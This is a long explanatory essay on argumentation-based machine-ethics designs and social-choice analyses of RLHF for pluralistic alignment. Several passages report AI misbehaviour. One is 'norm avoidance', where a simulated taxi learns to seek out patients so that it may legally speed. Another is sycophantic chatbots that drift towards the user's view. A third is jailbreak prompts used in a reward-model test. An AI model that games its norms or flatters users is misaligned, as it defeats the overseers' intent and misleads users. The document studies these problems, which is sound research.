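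The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the simple program went through every ranking when it could have stopped after finding one under which the argument was accepted and one under which it was rejected. The running time of Nofal's method also roughly tripled with each additional value between seven and nine, and he notes that it may grow exponentially. Still, the tests show that a typical random dispute takes much less computation than the worst case.

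A council saves less computation if it wants to publish every possible verdict instead of the status of one argument. For graphs with 30 arguments, Nofal's method for listing all the preferred extensions processed 116 of the 120 possible rankings of five values, and 171,225 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine.

Random graphs may be a poor guide to public disputes, where people aim their arguments at particular opponents and a few values attract most of the arguments. A benchmark of VAFs from real consultations, including the value rankings participants reported, would be a better test than either Nofal's graphs or ICCMA's.

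## How do AI designs based on argumentation decide, and can the decisions be audited?

A city council can collect arguments for weeks before it runs the calculation, but a device in someone's home may have to act within seconds, too quickly to consult its stakeholders first. Several researchers have therefore designed systems that store the stakeholders' views in advance and use argumentation to choose between them when a decision is needed.

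*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed of these designs. A *Jiminy* is a component that advises an AI system on what it ought to do. It represents each stakeholder by a set of norms. Most norms state an obligation, such as "if the device collects data, it should protect the user's privacy". Others grant an exception or define a term, for example by stating what counts as a contract.

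The Jiminy does nothing unless the situation triggers a norm. If all the stakeholders' norms then support the same action, the Jiminy recommends it. For instance, when a hospital's control system detects smoke, every stakeholder may want it to sound the alarm. The Jiminy needs argumentation only when the norms conflict.

### A smart speaker detects a threat

The main example is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up signs of a danger that could kill many people. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, a company registered in Norway.

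| Norm from | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | the speaker should comply with the law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business in Norway | it should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| User | the speaker collects data | it should protect users' privacy |
| User | the speaker detects a grave threat | it should report the threat to the authorities |
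| Manufacturer | the speaker detects a grave threat | it should collect data without the user's permission |
| Manufacturer | the company is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business in Norway |

Liao and colleagues treat three pairs of obligations as mutually incompatible: privacy and complying with the law, privacy and collecting data without permission, and the GDPR and collecting data without permission. Two other attacks are one-way. The privacy argument attacks the argument for reporting the threat, and the argument for collecting data without permission attacks the argument for complying with the law.

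The Jiminy then looks for a recommendation in up to four stages, using preferred semantics:

1. It considers each stakeholder separately. The law wants the speaker to comply with the law, and the manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission. The user's two norms conflict, and privacy defeats reporting. The three stakeholders still want incompatible things.
2. It puts all their arguments into one graph. This leaves two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. In the other, it protects privacy.
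3. It combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments. The manufacturer's definition of doing business in Norway triggers the law's norm about the GDPR, which neither stakeholder could have applied alone. This makes the dispute worse, because there are now three extensions: law, GDPR and reporting; data collection and reporting; and GDPR and privacy.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data. The law also outranks the user if there is a grave threat, and the user outranks the law if there isn't. Only one extension survives, so the speaker should comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

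Combining norms can also settle a dispute without giving one stakeholder precedence over another. In a variant of the example, the law has no norm about the GDPR but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Permissions override obligations in this system, and the third stage leaves a single extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

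The outcome of the main example would be hard to foresee from the precedence rules alone. None of the law's norms requires the speaker to report anything. The reporting norm came from the user, and her own privacy norm defeated it in the first stage. When the law's argument defeats the privacy argument, the argument for reporting has no attacker left. A user who had agreed that the law comes first in an emergency might be surprised that the speaker acted on her reporting norm, which she ranked below her privacy.

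Liao and colleagues suggest that, in sensitive applications, the Jiminy should stop at the earliest stage that settles the dispute, so that it favours one stakeholder over another only when necessary. For a self-driving car, they suggest going through as many stages as time allows, which could make the car's recommendation depend on the speed of its processor.

The choice of semantics also matters. Grounded semantics is usually a safe default, but it would work badly for the speaker. At the second stage it gives a single extension, which contains no obligations. Under the Jiminy's definitions, a dispute is over when there is a single extension without conflicting obligations, so a speaker that stopped there would receive an empty recommendation. Liao and colleagues chose preferred semantics partly for this reason, although it can leave several extensions even after the fourth stage. They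 don't prescribe a tie-breaker for that case, but they mention letting the device choose freely as one option.

### Should a smart home call the police?

The 2023 design has no fixed ranking of values, because Liao and colleagues doubt that stakeholders would agree on one. An earlier version, in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), did rank them. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. The home can leave the matter to the parents or alert the police.

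| Argument | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A: Tell the parents and not the police | parents | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B: Alert the police, because this is illegal | law | health, legality |
| C: Do not report customers to the police | manufacturer | good to consumers, privacy |
| D: Smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal | child | none |
| E: The smoking is recreational | sensors | none |

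A and B attack each other, and so do B and C. D attacks B, and E attacks D. There are two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. In a VAF, the value ranking would cancel some of the attacks. Here the ranking only helps to choose between the extensions, by comparing the sets of values their arguments promote.

The assumed ranking is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and, in last place, health. To compare sets of values, Liao and colleagues borrow two rules from earlier work on argumentation:

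- Under the *democratic* rule, set X is at least as good as set Y if, for every value in Y, X contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the *elitist* rule, X is at least as good as Y if Y contains some value that every value in X equals or outranks.

When the ranking is complete, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. The highest value in {B, E} is legality, which outranks every value in the other set, so the democratic rule selects calling the police. The lowest value in both sets is health, so the elitist rule results in a tie and leaves both options open.

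The rules' names are misleading for anyone who expects a vote. The democratic rule doesn't count supporters, and it selects calling the police although two of the three institutional stakeholders, the parents and the manufacturer, oppose it.

More strangely, a side can lose under the elitist rule by promoting an additional value. If the parents' argument didn't mention their child's health, the lowest value on their side would be "good to consumers", which ranks above health. The rule would then leave the matter to the parents.

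To predict the home's behaviour, a stakeholder would therefore need to know both the ranking and the comparison rule the home used. Liao and colleagues leave open who should set the ranking. They suggest that users could set it for a device that can't cause serious harm, and that certification authorities might supply rankings for other devices. They also warn that whoever enters their norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

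### Changing priorities with the context

Two designs from 2026 handle the ranking differently. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, lets the priorities change with the situation. Its example is a garden sprinkler that serves two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water.

In dry weather, watering the garden ranks above saving water, so the sprinkler runs. Rain activates a *context*, a set of changes to the model that apply when certain conditions hold. In the rain context, the garden will get watered whether or not the sprinkler runs, and watering it no longer ranks above saving water. Leaving the sprinkler off now serves both values, so CAVA recommends it.

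Both changes are necessary. If the designers had changed only the prediction about the garden, watering would still outrank saving water, so the argument about saving water would still lose. That would leave only the arguments that the garden gets watered with the sprinkler on and that it gets watered with the sprinkler off. CAVA would find the two options equally acceptable, so the sprinkler might run in the rain.

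If two active contexts conflict, CAVA uses the more specific one, which has all the other's conditions and at least one more. If neither is more specific, CAVA can't combine them. For example, an owner might have one context that puts watering first for newly sown grass and another that puts saving water first during shortages. If both applied, the owner would get no answer. The designer would have to foresee the combination and rewrite the contexts.

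CAVA also has its own rule for accepting arguments, which an auditor could easily miss. An argument is acceptable only if it attacks everything that attacks it, and defense by other arguments doesn't count. In a chain where A attacks B and B attacks C, CAVA rejects C, which all three standard semantics accept. Someone who checked a CAVA graph with standard software could therefore get a different answer.

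### Weighing the strongest objection

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, the moral theory that an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and only with reasons that anyone in their position could give. Different people's objections cannot be added together.

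In the example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the person it is now talking to, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker objects to disclosure because of privacy, with a weight of 3. The partner objects to secrecy because of autonomy, with a weight of 2, since the information would help the partner make better choices. Both weights meet the minimum for raising an objection, a filter adapted from the work on value-based filtering of premises. The privacy argument is stronger, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented, the privacy argument would fail and the assistant would tell the partner.

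If ten relatives also wanted to know, each with a weight of 2, the smoker would still win. This protects individuals from a majority with weaker complaints, which is an advantage in a home where one person is often outnumbered. But a difference of one point can outweigh any number of people, so it matters a great deal whether the smoker's 3 and the partner's 2 are on the same scale.

The weights are also easy to manipulate, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge. The partner could force a deadlock by reporting a weight of 3, or learn the secret by reporting a 4. The researchers expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context. That would stop the partner from exaggerating, but the designers would then decide whose objection is stronger. The framework doesn't explain how a weight shows that someone could reasonably reject a principle, and the researchers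 call that link informal.

### Evidence from examples and simulations

These papers support their designs with worked examples. The 2023 paper on the Jiminy also proves some formal properties, for instance that no extension contains two incompatible obligations. CAVA has no software implementation yet, and it models the values of a single agent, so someone would have to extend it before it could mediate between stakeholders. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people tended to trust contractualist reasoners more, including robots, but that research did not use their framework. A worked example shows that a design can produce a sensible answer in a case its creators chose, but it is little evidence of how often the answers would be sensible in a real home.

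The closest thing to an experiment comes from a University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), which adapts the Jiminy to supervise a simulated taxi. The taxi learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earn the most reward. The Jiminy judges whether the taxi has violated norms such as a ban on speeding, and the system converts these judgments into a training signal. Alcaraz tests whether the taxi can learn its job while keeping to the norms.

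The thesis lists several obstacles to using the original Jiminy in such a system. Building the graphs takes a lot of computation. The Jiminy cannot handle uncertainty, and it evaluates actions before they happen without adapting to their consequences. It also requires stakeholders to state everything explicitly, which may discourage them.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game its norms, for example by bringing about conditions in which a norm no longer applies. Suppose a taxi may speed when it is carrying a patient to hospital. It might learn to seek out patients so that it can speed. The argument graph for the moment when it speeds would look correct, because the exception does apply, so an auditor would have to examine the decisions that led up to it.

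Decisions are harder to audit when a Jiminy is used only to train the device. If the Jiminy checks every action before the device carries it out, the graph contains the actual reason why the device could or could not act. With training alone, the graph shows only why the supervisor approved or disapproved of an action. The taxi's later choices come from what it has learned, which may differ from what the training was meant to teach.

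The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes a project, running from 2025 to 2028, to develop a "Dialogue Jiminy" in which software representatives of the stakeholders try to persuade one another. The project plans proof-of-concept case studies, which may provide more evidence. The university's *Organization* page adds that language models will help extract norms and generate explanations. That could make the system much easier to use, but an auditor would then need to check that a fluent explanation matches the graph.

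### What an audit record must hold

Someone else can reproduce a decision only if the record contains everything that could have changed it. The smart speaker and smart home examples show how much that includes. Each row of the table below describes a change to one of these examples, with everything else kept the same.

| What the record must hold | A possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The home's sensors can't tell that the smoking is recreational | The home leaves the matter to the parents |
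| Arguments and attacks | The modeller doesn't treat privacy and complying with the law as incompatible | The speaker protects privacy and doesn't report the threat |
| Value labels | The law's argument doesn't promote health | The elitist rule selects calling the police instead of finding a tie |
| Value ranking | Responsibility ranks above legality | The democratic rule leaves the matter to the parents |
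| Rule for comparing sets | The home uses the elitist rule instead of the democratic one | Both options stay open |
| Semantics and stopping rule | The speaker uses grounded semantics and stops at the earliest settled stage | It gets an empty recommendation |
| Precedence rules | The user outranks the law during a threat | The speaker protects privacy and doesn't report the threat |

A full record would also state how the system breaks ties and what it does with an attack on a higher-ranked argument. A VAF deletes such an attack, but the 2023 Jiminy reverses it. The record would have to list the active contexts for CAVA, and each person's weights and thresholds for the contractualist framework.

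Most of this long list stays the same from one decision to the next, so a manufacturer could publish the norms, rankings and rules once for each version of the device. The device would then need to log only the facts it observed and the version it was running.

### Explaining and checking a result

With a complete record, one can explain a decision by tracing which arguments stand and which fall. Liao and colleagues give an explanation of this kind for the smart speaker. In answer to the question of why it reported the threat, it would run as follows:

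1. The speaker detected a grave threat, and one of the user's norms requires it to report such threats.
2. The only objection to reporting was that the speaker should protect users' privacy.
3. That objection fails because it conflicts with complying with the law, and the law outranks the user when there is a grave threat.
4. The argument for complying with the law stands. The privacy argument and the one for collecting data without permission both attacked it, but the law outranks the user and the manufacturer here.

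The same chain also explains why the speaker did not protect privacy, which may be what the user wants to know. Liao and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and a graph contains both the rejected and the accepted alternatives.

Some chains of explanation are circular. The 2019 paper explains the decision to call the police partly by saying that B stands because its attackers A and C fall, and that A and C fall because B attacks them. The same reasoning could defend leaving the matter to the parents, since A and C stand if B falls, and B falls if they stand. The decision depends on the democratic rule and on legality being ranked highest, so an accurate explanation has to put those first. Whenever arguments attack each other, a reader needs to check which step decided between them.

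People can also check a result without rerunning the program. In the 2025 solver competition, programs had to support certain answers with a *witness*, a set of arguments that proves the answer. Apostolakis and colleagues list what counts as a witness. If a program answers that an argument is in some complete extension, the witness is an admissible set that contains the argument. If it answers that an argument is not in every preferred extension, the witness can be a preferred extension without the argument or an admissible set that attacks the argument.

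In the second stage of the speaker example, the witnesses are small. The arguments for reporting the threat and for collecting data without permission are together enough to prove that reporting is defensible. They don't attack each other, and only the privacy argument attacks either of them, which the argument for collecting data attacks back. The privacy argument alone is enough to prove that reporting is not in every preferred extension, because it attacks reporting and also attacks both of its own attackers. A user could check either witness by hand in a minute, without trusting the manufacturer's software.

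A single set of arguments usually can't prove that an argument is in every preferred extension. For such answers, the competition's organisers checked a proof from a satisfiability solver. This is much better for an auditor than taking the answer on trust, but a user probably couldn't follow the proof.

### Is the graph itself right?

The main objection is that a trace shows why a conclusion follows from the graph, but not why the graph is right. In the smart speaker example, privacy is rejected because it conflicts with complying with the law, but the trace doesn't show why the two should be incompatible. The GDPR is itself a law that protects personal data, and it is compatible with privacy in the graph. Yet the recommendation is for the speaker to comply with the GDPR and not to protect its users' privacy.

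If the modeller removes this conflict, the precedence rules no longer affect the privacy argument. The argument for collecting data without permission still loses to the law's arguments, so the privacy argument has no effective attacker and defeats the argument for reporting. As a result, the smart speaker does not report a threat to many lives. The explanation therefore takes for granted the most consequential judgment in the example, which is that this conflict exists. Liao and colleagues say they aim to build a system in which stakeholders can specify and discuss their recommendations, not to settle what a smart speaker should do.

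One reply comes from research on *contestable AI*, which studies how people can challenge a system's decisions and get them corrected. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between contesting a system's output, the reasoning that led to it in a particular case, and the model as a whole. Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which excludes anyone who has taken a career break.

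An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal, but if she knows the rule, she can make the stronger objection that it penalises her for taking that leave. A regulator could object to the definition of continuous employment without referring to a particular applicant. The bank could then add an exception for parental leave. By contrast, many common explanation methods would tell the applicant only that her career break counted against her, not which rule to challenge.

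The same approach works for the speaker. A user can object that it should not have reported her, that obeying the law didn't require it to ignore her privacy, or that the law shouldn't outrank users whenever the device detects a possible threat. Each objection concerns a different part of the record. An investigator can change that part, rerun the calculation and see whether the decision would have been different. This lets people find particular mistakes and measure their effect, which is more than they can do with most AI systems, though it doesn't prove that the graph is right.

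Leofante and colleagues argue that for this to work, a system must explain itself, people must be able to give grounds for their challenge, the two must have a way to interact, and the system must be able to correct what was wrong. They find existing argumentation methods for each requirement but acknowledge that combining them into a complete system would take considerable engineering work. They wrote a position paper, so they don't test whether ordinary users would notice an error like the one in the speaker's graph.

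The reply also has limits that better engineering won't remove. People can challenge an argument they see in the record, but it is much harder to notice one that nobody entered. In the Jiminy, stakeholders can inspect one another's norms, which helps to expose omissions and bias. But Alcaraz warns that stored models of the stakeholders may reveal sensitive information, and a family may not want the manufacturer to read its rules about drugs. A reasonable compromise might be to give an independent auditor the full record and each stakeholder the parts that affected them.

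A right to contest a decision can help someone a bank has refused, because the bank can reverse the refusal, but it comes too late once a smart home has called the police. Stakeholders need to test the graph behind irreversible decisions like this before the device goes into use. A family could run its smart home through a list of imagined incidents, including some where the sensors are wrong, and object to any result it would not accept.

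## How does argumentation compare with voting for aligning AI with many people?

Developers shape popular chatbots largely through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), not argument graphs. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to these choices and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

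Training gives each answer a single score even when people disagree about it, so it combines their conflicting preferences into a collective ranking. *Social choice theory* is the study of ways to combine preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it to choose deliberately who gives feedback, what form the feedback takes and which rule combines it. The same choices arise in *constitutional AI*, where a model judges answers by a list of written principles, because somebody has to decide what goes on the list.

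In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

The Borda rule puts C first, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority (A over B), and B comes first. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

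### What a reward model computes when people disagree

Standard training uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the chance that someone prefers x is 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree, this training ranks answers by the Borda rule. An answer's Borda score is its win rate, meaning the average share of people who prefer it to another answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals the actual one. The model always predicts a higher win rate for an answer with a higher score, so its scores must rank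 the answers by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of welfare by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 0.9. Including the information would raise average welfare by 0.1 units. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them, so the answer with the information loses 80% of the comparisons and the training steers the chatbot away from it.

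The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y. The developer adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. X now gets 120 Borda points and Y gets 140, so Y wins even though most people still prefer X. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models generate many such near-duplicates. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone has to define "close". A VAF does not have this problem, because a copy of an argument with the same value and the same attacks is accepted exactly when the original is.

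Developers can use voting rules other than the Borda rule, and An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives for some of them in *Differential Voting*. One is *Copeland's rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It would choose X in the example above. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before training are using Copeland's rule, whether or not they intend to.

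### When everyone prefers the same answer

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. The Borda rule ensures this as long as the reward model can score every answer independently. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features that many answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features, can give the lower score to the answer that everyone prefers.

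In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle in a constitution as a voter. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another can still get a lower score. More flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks, can have the same problem.

According to Hollender and Kraiczy, the failure occurs because the model cannot fit every comparison well, and fitting gives more weight to comparisons that are common or involve very different answers. The model may get a unanimous preference between two similar answers wrong because correcting it would barely improve the overall fit. They prove that a linear model does respect unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Even then, the model can contradict majority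 preferences that are consistent with one another.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add unanimous and majority preferences to the training problem as explicit constraints. They let an answer's score depart from the linear formula where necessary but keep the total departure small. Since only the linear part can score new answers, they also penalise its mistakes. On a dataset of human preferences about deliberation, the linear part violated 16.12% fewer of the constraints than a standard linear model, an improvement that still left most of the violations.

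Combining value rankings can also overrule a unanimous group, as it did with the two-member diesel panel. The cause there was a collective ranking that neither member held, rather than a shortage of features. In both cases, it would help to check whether a result contradicts anything everyone agrees on before using it.

### How much welfare can a vote lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far training can fall short of what people want on average. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people may get only half of what was possible.

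The size of the loss depends on how reliably people choose the answer they prefer, which a number β measures. If people would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. When each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for this β. Average welfare may therefore be as low as 43% of the best possible.

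An example based on their proof shows why more data would not help. Suppose 2.3% of people value answer *a* at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values *a* at 0 and all other answers at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses *a*, while everyone else barely cares and chooses almost at random. These effects balance, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The average welfare from *a* is 2.34 times that from any other answer, but the data don't distinguish *a* from the rest. If there are many answers, a method will probably choose one other than *a*.

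*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a mix of answers to which people would not, on average, prefer any other mix. RLHF does worse, with a distortion above 2.34 but at most its square, about 5.5, if training can change the chatbot freely. In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's bound stays the same.

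Asking each person for a second comparison could help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then aim for any balance between average welfare and fairness, which one comparison per person does not allow.

A VAF cannot provide this kind of bound because it does not record how many people hold a view or how much they care. Two populations with very different welfare at stake can therefore produce the same graph and verdict.

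### Preserving minority views

Both RLHF and NLHF can ignore a very large minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. If training can change the chatbot freely, both methods make it give the slightly more popular answer every time, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses its behaviour completely.

Kim and colleagues instead use the comparisons to estimate what share of people could have each answer as their favourite. The chatbot gives each answer with a probability that reflects this share. The match is only approximate, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The largest probability a group can get for its favourite answer depends on the group's size, and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

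*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) also proposes training several reward models, so that the share of models that prefer an answer matches the share of people who do. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y. A single reward model has to rank X above Y as if everyone agreed, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Two models with weights of 70% and 30% can match the split exactly. Finding a perfect set of models is computationally hard in general, but the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

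*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm for systems that can give different answers to different groups of users. The algorithm achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. This means the group got roughly 93% of the welfare that the best single choice for it would have given, instead of 78%.

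These methods work by varying the output between people or occasions. A chatbot can do that, but a city's ban on diesel cars applies to every driver, and a smart home either calls the police or does not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns more generally that pluralistic methods change who the voters are but do not by themselves fix the flaws in the voting rule.

### The two approaches side by side

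The table compares a VAF with voting on a system's outputs, as in training on human feedback.

| Criterion | Value-based argumentation | Voting on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information required | Arguments, attacks, value labels and a ranking | Choices between pairs of answers |
| Number of people | Many people can submit rankings, but someone has to build each graph | Very many, with as little as one comparison each |
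| Ties | Opposing arguments can remain undecided | One vote can reverse the result, unless a lottery shares it |
| Guarantees in advance | A single answer under known conditions; some conclusions hold under every ranking | Limits on lost welfare; respect for unanimous preferences in some settings |
| Minorities | One good argument can defeat a popular view, if its value ranks high enough | A small group usually loses, unless the method varies the output |
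| Manipulation | People can misreport rankings and add, withhold or relabel arguments | People can misreport preferences, and developers choose which answers to compare |
| Cost | Slow to collect and usually quick to compute | Quick for each person, but training needs many comparisons |
| Reasons for a losing party | The argument that defeated theirs and the ranking that allowed it | The number of people who preferred something else |

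Voting's clearest advantage is coverage. A reward model can score answers to new prompts, whereas a VAF decides only the dispute it describes. A chatbot answers a huge range of questions, so using VAFs would require a new graph for each one or a stored set of norms like the Jiminy's.

Argumentation collects richer information than voting. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. They note that free-text comments were natural and informative but, in 2024, not usable for training. Arguments are much like these comments. Language models have made arguments easier to use, but the models still make mistakes when turning debates into graphs.

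Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in an experiment what can go wrong when a single score mixes two values. They used a dataset in which people had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, then tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
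| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the researchers judged answers by the bottom of the range. An answer that is very good by one value and very bad by the other then scores poorly. This halved the rate of harmful choices and reduced helpfulness only slightly.

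A VAF would keep the two values separate from the start. Even with harmlessness ranked first, it would be more useful than the second model in the table, because the ranking matters only when an argument about harm attacks an argument about helpfulness, and a harmless prompt would produce no such attack. But to construct an argument about harm, something would have to recognise the harm in the prompt, and jailbreaks work by making that difficult.

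The two approaches also differ in what a losing party learns. Someone who loses a vote learns that more people wanted something else, which may satisfy her if she thinks the vote was fair. If she loses in a VAF, she learns which argument defeated hers and can try to answer it. That is more useful to her unless she lost only because of how the values were ranked, in which case she will want to know who chose the ranking.

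### Is a value ranking a vote in disguise?

Liao and colleagues, who designed the Jiminy, reject majority rule for moral questions, and no stage of their procedure counts how many stakeholders hold a view. This position is appealing in the secret cigarette case, where the number of curious relatives does not seem to be a good reason for the home assistant to tell them.

A social choice theorist can reply that the Jiminy aggregates views too. Its rule that the law outranks the user during a grave threat determines whose view prevails, as does any ranking of values. In Arrow's terms, a rule that always follows one stakeholder in certain circumstances makes that stakeholder a dictator in those circumstances. Social choice theory provides tests for such rules, including whether they treat people equally and respect unanimous preferences. A manufacturer that sets a ranking in the factory may never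 apply those tests, and an argument graph can make the manufacturer's choice look like the outcome of a debate.

The reply is right that a ranking needs a justification from outside the graph, but people don't have to vote on every decision to provide one. A legislature can vote once on how to balance privacy against other goods, and a home assistant can then protect the smoker's secret even when everyone else in the house wants to hear it. People would vote on general priorities, and the assistant would use argumentation to apply them.

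LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also treats alignment as mainly a problem of governance rather than algorithm design. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He thinks institutions have to keep managing the conflict, and the people a system affects need ways to contest how those institutions set its goals. Both a voting rule and a value ranking would need this oversight.

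Other critics think aggregation hides disagreement that people ought to see. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is using them. A chatbot may therefore express a wide range of views across its users without challenging any of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that aggregation is still necessary but do not think it is enough. They also want chatbots to point out conflicts between values and to change position only for good reasons. In small tests, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move towards the user's view and rarely gave good grounds for doing so.

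Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. They judged how the models handled the difficulty, as well as whether the answers looked acceptable. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled it properly, and another 13.5% did so partly. For example, some answers that looked mainstream merged stakeholders' different positions into one. The researchers present this as a pilot, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

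Neither voting nor argumentation can fully satisfy these critics when a system has to take a single action. A smart speaker, for example, must either report a threat or not. But both methods can record the disagreement. A council can publish the vote totals, or the arguments that lost and the attacks that its ranking cancelled. A VAF can do slightly more, because an accepted set may include an objection that the decision overrides, such as f, the traffic objection in the city example.

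### Voting on values, then arguing

The simplest way to combine the approaches is to let people vote on the ranking of values and use a VAF to derive decisions from it. This is the first of the routes that Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi studied. People would vote once, and the ranking could apply to many disputes. Strategic misreporting would also be harder, because people would not yet know which disputes the ranking would decide.

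The evidence for this design is mixed and consists mainly of theorems and examples. A majority vote on how to rank the values works well when there are two, but with three or more it can lead to a different verdict from the one most people hold, as it did on the diesel panel.

It is also unclear whether people would recognise a verdict derived from their own ranking. In the Argentine experiments, VAFs often failed to predict which arguments students would accept. A council using this design should test the ranking on a few familiar disputes before adopting it, so that residents can see what they are voting for.

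### Arguing first, then voting

A group can instead use argument to narrow the dispute and then vote on what remains. In the city example, e and f survive every ranking, so nobody needs to vote on them. Three complete verdicts are still possible: {b, c, e, f}, {b, d, e, f} and {a, d, e, f}. Voting on whole verdicts is safer than voting on single arguments, because separate votes can produce a combination that no ranking supports.

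The middle verdict lies between the other two: it differs from the first only in accepting d instead of c, and from the last only in accepting b instead of a. If residents judge each verdict by how close it is to their own, nobody puts the middle one last, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. If neither the first nor the last verdict is the favourite of more than half the residents, the middle one beats both. A resident also cannot gain by misreporting her favourite, since a false report could only move the result further from it.

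In the 23-voter example, by contrast, each option was somebody's last choice, which made the cycle possible. Arguing before voting can therefore make a difficult vote easier. It is unclear how often this happens, because the city dispute is invented and residents may not judge verdicts by closeness.

In the diesel dispute, arguing before voting settles nothing, because none of the seven arguments survives every ranking. The experts would have to vote on the ban itself, and they would accept it by two to one without sharing a reason. The graph would still show them that they disagree about two comparisons, fairness against the environment and the economy against fairness, which they could discuss before voting.

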